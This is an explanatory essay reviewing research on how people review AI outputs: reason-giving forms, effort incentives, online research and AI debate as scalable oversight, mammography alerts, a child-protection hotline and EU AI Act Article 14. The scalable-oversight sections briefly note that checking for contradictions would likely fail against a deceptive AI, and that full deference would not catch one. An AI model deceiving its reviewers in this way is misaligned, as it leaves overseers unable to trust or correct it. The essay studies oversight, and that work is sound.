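Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people to examine the AI's reasoning instead of defending their own. They recruited 214 people online for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, participants first saw the AI's plan, which listed the steps it would follow, and then a draft based on that plan. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (an unsuitable step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps) that carried over into the draft.

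Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered questions about the plan, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed in including it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

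People who answered the question about assumptions missed the planted errors least often, and those who answered the what-if question missed them most often. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the inconclusive comparison with the control group doesn't establish that it reduced over-reliance at all. Answering both kinds of question also brought no detectable improvement, although people rated the combination most helpful.

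The paper's adjusted analysis contradicts its raw results. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions question, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if question, which reverses the order in the raw results. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. Most likely, the analysis swapped right and wrong judgements. If so, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of a wrong judgement compared with no question. But the paper reports two conflicting significance tests for that comparison, so the benefit is only a possibility.

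If the assumptions question works better, the selective-accessibility account of anchoring may explain why. A person who explains what would go wrong if a step failed is listing reasons the step matters, and those reasons support the plan. One of the 12 interviewees said that the what-if question "helped to see the importance of each plan step". A question about what the AI took for granted is more likely to produce an objection. Another interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, but after looking for assumptions realized that the plan relied on information missing from the source material.

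Both questions often led interviewees to go back to source material they had barely looked at, which simply asking them to reconsider might not do. But each question started from a step already in the plan, so neither helped much with the task where the AI had left out a step.

### Supplying the right figure

In both experiments, people had to write reasons or answer questions whether or not they agreed with the AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a requirement that applied only to people who disagreed. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and the AI's figure, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. Half the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The researchers scored each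 person's answers on seven figures, four of which were wrong.

People who had to supply corrections flagged fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the researchers had expected, but they also flagged fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found no effect on accuracy.

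Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement. That is a natural interpretation where the AI's figure was wrong, because a participant could avoid searching the table by clicking "correct". But a participant who suspected an error, looked up the right value and found that it matched the AI's had engaged more. Both behaviours would reduce the number of flags, and the published results do not show how common each was.

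One difficult table may also have made the requirement look better than it was. The AI's figure there was right, but to recognise this people had to know two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% judged the figure correctly. That table probably produced most of the mistaken flags. Anything that made people more inclined to accept figures would have improved their results on it.

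Participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when spotting them required applying the rules about which emissions count. A reviewer who cannot apply those rules will struggle to supply the right figure, even if she suspects the AI's is wrong.

Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no meaningful difference, which is evidence against lasting anchoring on a first impression of the AI.

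Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers had measured it a week earlier for 1,230 of the participants. People with less favourable views of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also flagged more of the right ones. Their suspicion helped in this test, where the AI was wrong four times out of seven. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it could easily make them less accurate than people with more favourable views.

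### The cost of disagreeing

The experiments distributed the work in different ways.

| Design | Work needed to accept | Work needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | A click and a reason | A click and a reason |
| Questions about the plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | Answers to the questions | The same answers, and feedback describing the fault |
| Required correction (Beck and colleagues) | A click | A click, a search for the right figure and an entry |

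A prompt that makes disagreement more laborious than agreement rewards agreement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to explain why this can affect even a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose that she gains γ from a right decision, loses β from a wrong one and spends effort worth λ if she works out the answer herself. Let P(AI) be the chance that the AI is right and P(H) the chance that she would be right on her own. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

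P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

If a decision-maker would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, she should think for herself, provided that thinking takes no effort. If avoiding the effort is worth 15% of what is at stake (γ + β), she does better to accept the AI's answer whenever the AI is right more than 65% of the time, as it is here. She then over-relies on the AI without any anchoring or automation bias, so a warning about bias would not help her.

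The researchers then tried paying people for the effort. They had 180 participants classify distorted photographs, with the AI's label and confidence shown on the screen. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve it themselves. A third earned 3 pence for a right answer, but its bonus for solving was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

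The bonuses had a large effect on behaviour. People in the first group accepted the AI's label without attempting the problem 51% of the time, compared with 13% in the second group and 20% in the third. Accuracy hardly differed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group.

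Many people took the bonus without thinking the problem through. In the second group, people chose to solve a problem and then entered the AI's own label 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. One participant admitted solving tasks to collect the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was correct. This bonus rewarded a visible act of independence and produced a great many such acts, whereas Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy changed very little. Paying bank officers for each override would probably increase the number of overrides without necessarily improving their quality.

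### A form that requires reasons only for rejection

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan. The officer can accept the recommendation with one click. To reject it, she must choose a reason from a list and write a paragraph, which takes five minutes. Suppose also that she cares enough about a right decision to spend up to 20 minutes turning a certain mistake into one. She has already read the file and believes there is a chance q that the recommendation is wrong. If she weighs her time against the outcome, she rejects it only when

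q > 1/2 + (minutes to reject − minutes to accept) / (2 × 20)

The right-hand side is 1/2 + 5/40, or 62.5%, so she accepts a recommendation that she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. On a busy day, when a right decision is worth only 10 minutes to her, the threshold rises to 75%. If the form required five minutes of writing for either decision, the effort would be equal and she would reject any recommendation that she thought was more likely wrong than right.

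The UK Home Office uses a form of this kind with Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends immigration decisions and enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, draws on staff training materials that the group obtained through freedom of information requests. It reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. EIN, an immigration law information service, cites a Guardian report that officials must also tick boxes giving their reasons when they reject a recommendation, but click a single button to accept one.

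In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025) argues that these features discourage adequate scrutiny. In an ICO document, the Home Office says that IPIC follows business rules and "is not trained", that staff consider every recommendation, and that they have no targets for accepting or rejecting. The lack of targets does not answer the complaint, because the form favours acceptance even without them. But we can't tell from a description of the form how many wrong recommendations officials accept because of it.

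There is a case for requiring more work from people who disagree with a model. If the model is usually better than its reviewers, a higher threshold for overriding it may block more bad overrides than good ones, and Beck and colleagues' participants were no less accurate when they had to supply corrections. An agency may also need a record of why its staff departed from a standard procedure. However, the threshold in the loan example depends on how long the form takes and how busy the officer is, not on the model's accuracy. Some agencies make disagreement even harder by requiring a supervisor to approve overrides.

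A form that requires reasons only for rejections also produces results that are hard to interpret. If officers reject 2% of recommendations, their managers cannot tell whether the other 98% were sound or whether officers accepted some they doubted to avoid five minutes of writing.

Requiring reasons for both decisions removes the imbalance but can take a lot of time. An officer who handles 40 files a day and agrees with the model on 36 of them would spend three more hours writing. She would probably soon start pasting in the same sentence, as some of Tao and colleagues' students did within one class. A bank could limit the requirement to files on which the model is least reliable, or let officers reject a recommendation as easily as they accept it.

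Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether the AI's output is correct and another group correct whatever the first flags. The officer could then object with one click and leave the write-up to a colleague. Agreeing would be no less work for her than objecting, but the bank would pay for the colleague's time, and some officers might flag too many outputs if objecting took so little effort.

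## Checking an AI's answers through online research

A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer can also look it up, but this is difficult when the AI has expertise in the subject and she doesn't. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods people can use to check systems with more expertise than their own. Developers need such methods partly because they train models on people's judgements, so training can reinforce mistakes that evaluators approve.

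Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested simple forms of oversight in two experiments, which a longer 2025 version of the paper describes in full. Participants chose between two answers to questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In both experiments the AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. This was vague but true, unlike the 85% figure that Rastogi and colleagues gave their participants.

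### Arguments for both answers

In the first experiment, 192 participants recruited online each answered four questions. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without consulting any other source, and then gave a final probability. Before the chat, half read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, as a ready-made way of considering the opposite, while the control group went straight to the chat. Everyone received tips on cross-examining the AI, such as restarting the conversation and asking again to see whether its answer changed.

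Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, the control group was right 69% of the time and the group that had read both arguments 73%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the AI alone, and the control group did significantly worse than the AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than the control group (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. They found no matching loss of accuracy when the AI was right. But the arguments made people more cautious. Someone who started at 50% would typically finish 74% confident in the AI's answer after reading both arguments, and 83% confident without them. Because the AI was usually right, this caution made people's probabilities less accurate, with an average error score of 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329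 without them.

The published figures also suggest a small loss of accuracy on questions the AI got right. Each person faced one question that the AI got wrong. With about 96 people in each group, a simple comparison on that question would need roughly 22 extra correct answers to reach p < 0.001, but the group's total gain across all questions was only about 15. The other seven or so would have to be offset by answers lost on questions the AI got right, a fall of two or three percentage points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a loss of that size would outweigh the gain on questions it got wrong.

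Across both groups, participants found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI had been wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of those 72, the AI simply gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, so skilful questioning exposed about one in five of the AI's 192 original errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

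### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions at $17.50 per question. For every question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving a final probability. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, one suggestion for a Lojban translation was to look up the exact meaning of a verb. The control group did not receive these research questions.

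Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions also seem to have made people doubt the AI's correct answers more, but not its wrong ones. By the end, the group with the questions had moved less towards the AI's answer than the other group when it was right, and equally far when it was wrong.

Poor guidance may explain this result. Experts judged only 39% of the research questions for the 12 problems the AI got wrong likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Incentives may have mattered too. Among the first 67 participants, those with research questions did slightly but significantly worse than the control group. Among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, there was no such difference.

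In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But if people weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, because evidence tends to favour the truth. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Participants began by believing that the AI was probably right, and may have treated support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, so another possible explanation is that the web happened to be misleading on those questions.

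Participants' explanations fit the researchers' account. One participant found no information that "specifically disputed" a wrong answer, concluded that the AI must be correct, and became more confident in the answer.

How much an unsuccessful search for objections should count depends on how likely it was to find any. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, or odds of 3 to 1, and her search finds only supporting material. If that would happen for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, her odds should triple to 9 to 1, or 90%. But a wrong legal answer usually contains plenty of correct law, so the search may find only support for 80% of wrong answers too. Her odds should then rise only to 3 × 90/80, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77%. She will be overconfident if she assumes the search would expose most wrong answers when it would expose few.

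### Starting from the answer or from the question

Knowing the AI's answer can also change what a reviewer searches for. Suppose the AI says a court can hear a witness's second-hand account because it falls under an exception to the hearsay rule. A reviewer checking that answer might search for "hearsay exceptions", find a long list and decide that one of them fits. If she had started by asking whether the court could hear the account, she would have been more likely to also read the arguments against it.

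In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies, with nearly 10,000 people, on how search terms affect whether people update their beliefs. In one study, participants rated how healthy they thought caffeine was, searched Google and rated it again. Their original beliefs predicted their final ones more strongly when they chose their own search terms than when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Few people seem to choose search terms deliberately to confirm what they believe. In a related study about the health effects of foods and drinks, only 8% said they had done so.

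People who ran a second search of their own were no less influenced by their original beliefs than people who searched once, though this study had only 130 participants. Asking people to imagine how the opposite search might have affected their beliefs worked better. Without this prompt, people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more favourable to it than people assigned to search for its risks. When the researchers gave the prompt first, the gap fell to 0.87 points.

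Leung and Urminsky also built a search engine that mixed broader results with those for the user's own search term. The mixed results changed users' beliefs, and users found them just as useful and relevant. But the researchers measured beliefs on questions without a single correct answer, so their studies do not show that broader results make people more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues have a little evidence on how well people do when they research a question without seeing the AI's answer. A separate group of ten people answered the same 48 questions by searching online. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the people in the main experiment, who had seen the AI's answers. But their scores varied much more. Two of the ten beat all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got only 50% and 58% right. The narrower range in the main experiment is what one would expect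 if most people there ended up giving the AI's answer.

When researchers work without seeing the AI's answer, their agreement with it is also stronger evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that a researcher is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 100 questions with two options each, they would agree on about 62, and the shared answers would be right 89% of the time. An institution could then send the other 38 questions to a specialist. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because some questions are hard for both. Ten people are also too few to establish how well this would work.

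Research can also mislead people without biased searching. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people became more likely to believe false or misleading news articles when they searched online to check them. In one experiment, 1,010 Americans rated such an article, then searched and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false or misleading.

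The people who gave up a correct answer were more likely misled by bad information they found than by confirmation bias, since they moved away from what they already believed. In another experiment that recorded people's search results, the harm was concentrated among those whose results included lower-quality sources. A new false story may have few reliable pages about it, so a search can return sites that repeat it.

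Research can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos about the pandemic less credible after searching online. A second round of research is therefore more likely to correct a reviewer when she can find more reliable information about the AI's claim.

### Comparing reviewers with simple deference

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare oversight methods with always accepting the AI's answer. When a question has two possible answers, a reviewer does better than this policy only if more than half of her overrides are right.

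In the main experiment, anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would have got 36 of the 48 questions right. A reviewer who overrode it ten times and was right six times would have scored 36 + 6 − 4 = 38. If she had been right only four times, she would have scored 34. To beat the AI's score, she needed to be right in more than half of her overrides. A quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, so random overrides would be right 25% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, random overrides would be right 5% of the time, and the reviewer would still need to exceed 50%.

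In the first experiment, the published figures imply that participants departed from the AI's original answer about 175 times, including cases where they ended up undecided. They were right in 72 of these cases (41%), which was much better than chance but not enough to do better than always accepting the AI's answer.

An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed more encouraging, because people who consulted a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. The researchers suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This evidence is indirect, since people may also send more messages when a question is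 harder.

That strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a reviewer knows the answers to 8 of the 30 it gets wrong. Together they score 78. If a newer model makes five mistakes and she knows the answer to one of them, she adds one point. In both cases she contributes her own knowledge, which doesn't show that she can judge an answer on a subject she doesn't know.

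Always deferring to the AI is hard to beat on average accuracy, but it would be a poor policy if the AI became less reliable or tried to deceive people, because nobody would notice. An institution might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a reviewer who could catch such a change. The freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that requiring reviewers to research every answer does not guarantee they would catch it.

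Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested and to questions with two options. They say their results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general, and that confirmation bias may be weaker when the reviewers are experts or the answers are easier to check. The models they used date from 2023, and they did not test longer debates, which other researchers have since tried with human judges.

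### Debates between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on debate with 507 people. The questions concerned unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged each experiment so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic.

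In the main comparison, participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another group questioned a single AI assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

This evidence for showing people both sides is promising but not strong. Judging from the percentages, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a single AI, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it.

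Other participants read a debate and then discussed the question in small groups. Reading the debate seemed to help, raising accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further, leaving it at 62.2%. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When the researchers calculated group votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

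Deferring to an AI's direct answer would still have been far more accurate. Five other AI models, which the researchers had chosen as weaker than the debaters, answered the same questions without a debate and were right between 85% and 93% of the time. Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant for situations in which people cannot trust an AI's direct answer, but a judge who is right 58% of the time provides only a weak check in those situations.

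*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) also found that debate helped human judges more than a single AI adviser did, by 4–10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People with mainstream beliefs gained the most, with accuracy on COVID-19 claims rising by up to 15.2%. Sceptics had the most to correct, because they had initially misjudged the claims, but they improved by only 4.7%.

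## Second reviews in working systems: breast screening and a child-protection hotline

Most of the second rounds described so far were in experiments, where nobody's treatment or safety depended on the answers. Breast screening in Germany and a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania provide evidence from daily work. In the screening programme, software prompts radiologists to look again at certain mammograms. At the hotline, staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the highest scores, and a software fault made some scores wrong.

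### An alert after a normal reading

Two radiologists independently read each mammogram in Germany's national screening programme. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which can recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites could use AI software from the company Vara. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara. The analysis covers 461,818 women who attended screening between July 2021 and February 2023.

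The software rates each mammogram before a radiologist opens it. It tags a little over half of them as "normal" in the worklist. It also rates about 1.5% as highly suspicious but doesn't show this at first. If the radiologist records one of these as normal, an alert called the "safety net" marks the suspicious area and prompts her to keep or change her reading. This is the decide-first order, with advice only after a disagreement, but her first reading is not entirely unaided because she can see that the mammogram has no "normal" tag.

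In 260,739 of the examinations, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The table follows the alert through this group.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all examinations |
| Radiologist had read it as normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed her reading | 1,077 | 48% |
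| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists changed their reading after nearly half of the alerts, far more often than in the experiments on dog X-rays and prostate scans. The alert appeared in about one examination in 117, concerned a single question and marked where to look. This made it harder to ignore than a triangle in a list of 33 findings. Accepting it was also a small commitment, because colleagues would discuss the case before anyone recalled the woman.

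Radiologists in the mammogram experiment also accepted many wrong categories, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself a good sign. The later stages are more informative. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 13% of the other women recalled in the same group. Accepted alerts also led to 337 recalls that found no cancer and another 536 cases that the conference discussed and dismissed.

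Nobody could yet tell how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct. If 5% of those women had cancer, radiologists dismissed about 58 correct warnings, but if none did, every rejection spared a woman needless worry. Checking the break-even condition requires this figure, which the paper leaves to a follow-up of two to three years, by which time most missed tumours should have been found.

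Some of the 204 cancers may also have been harmless. Sixty-one of them (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 19% of the group's other cancers. In this condition, abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and sometimes they never would. Finding them early can save a woman's life or lead to treatment she never needed, and doctors usually cannot tell which.

### How many cancers the alert added

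Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alert, which probably overstates the alert's contribution. They count an alert as accepted when a radiologist changes her reading, regardless of the other radiologist's verdict. In ordinary double reading, one suspicious verdict is enough to call a conference, so some of the 204 cases might have gone to conference without the alert. Radiologists also knew that the software would warn them about a highly suspicious image. If this made them a little quicker to record "normal", some of the mistakes that the alert corrected were partly due to their relying on it.

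Researchers usually settle such doubts by comparing women whose radiologists had the alert with similar women whose radiologists did not. The AI rated mammograms in both groups and classed 3,140 in the control group as highly suspicious, without alerting the radiologists. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned to the groups, so researchers could not simply take the difference in cancers found among the highly suspicious mammograms as the effect of using the software.

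But radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Some read all the "normal" mammograms with it and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the control group had a disproportionate share of worrying cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis.

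They corrected for it by weighting the groups so that they had the same mix of radiologists reading the images and the same share of images the AI had tagged as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment doubles the difference in cancers found and reverses the difference in recalls. It may well be right, since other statistical methods gave similar results and a test with a made-up intervention found no effect, as expected. But the weights can balance the groups only on recorded information. If a radiologist glimpsed a lump on an untagged mammogram and switched to her usual viewer, she would have moved a likely cancer into the control group, and the weights would not have corrected for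 that.

The adjusted gain is one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The cancers credited to the alert come to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alert could plausibly account for most of the gain. But even with random assignment, this comparison would measure the effect of the software as a whole. Radiologists who used it also had the "normal" tags, which may have let them concentrate on harder images. A trial of the alert alone would give every radiologist the same viewer and tags and switch the alert on at random, perhaps by site or by week.

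Another option is to bring in the AI after people have finished. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, added an AI as an extra reader after standard double reading and sent the cases it flagged to a further review. If two people had already cleared a mammogram, a cancer found in that review was one that double reading had missed, so there is no doubt about whether the other radiologist would have caught it. People may still read less carefully, though, if they know that an AI will follow.

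### Errors that trigger no alert

The safety net prompts radiologists to reconsider only when they have found nothing suspicious. It does not alert them when they suspect cancer but the AI classifies the mammogram as normal.

This makes sense because a suspicious reading already gets a second round in the consensus conference. In the AI group, almost two-thirds of these conferences ended without a recall. A normal reading from both radiologists used to be final, so the alert adds a second look where a mistake can be fatal.

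Still, the conferences recalled many women who did not have cancer. In the AI group, 8,032 mammograms went to a conference although the AI had tagged them as normal. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. Cancelling all of those recalls would have spared 1,885 women needless tests but missed the 20 cancers. That would be worthwhile only if missing one cancer were no worse than about 94 needless recalls, and few people would accept that. A second look at these cases could do better than cancelling every recall if radiologists were good at picking out the 20 women with cancer, but PRAIM did not test whether they were.

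The "normal" tag may already reduce needless recalls, because radiologists see it before they read the image. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it could "exploit automation bias" in this way. The same bias could also lead radiologists to miss a cancer. They spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If both they and the AI miss a tumour, no alert follows. The software also gives no guidance on the roughly 40% of mammograms that it rates as neither normal nor highly suspicious.

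### Wrong scores at a hotline

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls the child-protection hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Starting in August 2016, workers also saw a score from 1 to 20. For each child involved in the call, two models estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home and the chance that someone would call about the child again. The screen showed the highest of the resulting scores.

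If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation. A worker could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval, which was not needed to open an investigation.

The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros for certain facts, so a parent with a criminal record could appear to have none. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

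The fault created a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control vary a condition much as an experimenter would. Suppose two calls both showed a score of 13, but one should have shown 18. A worker who relied only on the displayed score would be equally likely to investigate either call. If workers investigated the miscored call more often, they must have used something other than the displayed score.

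Workers departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They also departed from the "mandatory" label more often when it was wrong, investigating 66% of all calls with the label but 57% of those that should not have had it. The gap between right and wrong labels is larger than these nine points, because the 66% includes calls with wrong labels.

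The results of the investigations support the same conclusion. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers who visited the family offered it services more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other investigated calls in that range. This evidence is partly independent because a different person made the later decision, though that person may have relied on the same family history.

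Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. They may have considered an unnecessary visit a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

### What the workers could see

A worker had heard the caller describe what was happening, and the model had no access to that conversation. She could also look up the family's records in the county's data system, which were still correct because the zeros affected only the model's inputs. Green and Chen's participants had almost no extra evidence of this kind.

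These errors were also the easiest kind to catch. If a score left out a parent's criminal record, workers could find that record in a few clicks. Like the flipped predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, the wrong scores conflicted with information in the file. The study therefore shows little about whether workers could spot a score that was wrong even though the data behind it were complete and correct, as when a family with a troubled history is now doing well.

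The pattern also doesn't show that workers noticed anything odd about the scores. A worker who decided from the call and the records, without looking at the score, would produce much the same pattern, because the corrected score summarises those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that workers did change their behaviour once the tool arrived. Before then, workers investigated 58% of the calls that the tool would have labelled "mandatory"; afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so workers had shifted their investigations towards families with higher scores.

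One finding complicates that reply. Among calls that deserved the label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, calls with wrongly low scores should have been investigated less often. Perhaps workers had learned from the tool which facts in the records to look for, or perhaps the calls with badly wrong scores were unusually alarming. The researchers could not test either idea because they had only past records and could not vary the conditions.

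The approval rule added a second review by another person, but staff still overruled a third of the "mandatory" labels. We can't tell how much the rule discouraged them, because the figures cover only final decisions. They leave out workers who wanted to overrule a label but did not bother to ask, and those whose supervisor refused. In the terms of the loan-officer example, the rule made one kind of recommendation harder to reject. Workers needed no approval to investigate calls with a wrongly low score, and those were the errors they corrected best.

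De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the workers' success. All of them had learned to judge calls before the score existed, which may not be true of people hired since. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. If it had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have discovered the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

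This study found no sign that selective overruling widened racial gaps, as some studies of judges and risk scores have found. After the tool arrived, the rate of investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that qualified for the "mandatory" label, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of a reviewer

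Both institutions introduced their second reviews voluntarily. European law now sets some requirements, beginning with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular case.

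None of this amounts to a second round of deliberation. A provider could arguably satisfy the provision on automation bias with a training module and an on-screen warning, although general warnings have done little to reduce anchoring in experiments. Article 14 does not specify whether the reviewer should decide before seeing the score, how much time she should have, or whether overruling the system may take more work than accepting it. A rule like Allegheny County's would probably comply, since workers could overrule the label with approval.

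The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies a person in a crowd by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

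How much a second reviewer adds depends on how independently the two people judge. Suppose that each reviewer alone would accept 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will accept only 9% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always copies it, the figures stay at 30% and 90%. Real pairs will fall in between, partly because both people see the same two photographs and the same suggestion from the software.

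An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and to include the system's operator. An operator who has just seen the software's match cannot easily give an independent opinion. To get one, an agency could show the second reviewer several similar faces without marking the software's choice, but the Act does not require this.

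As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
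| Systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Private companies will also be exempt from the rules for any system that was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14.

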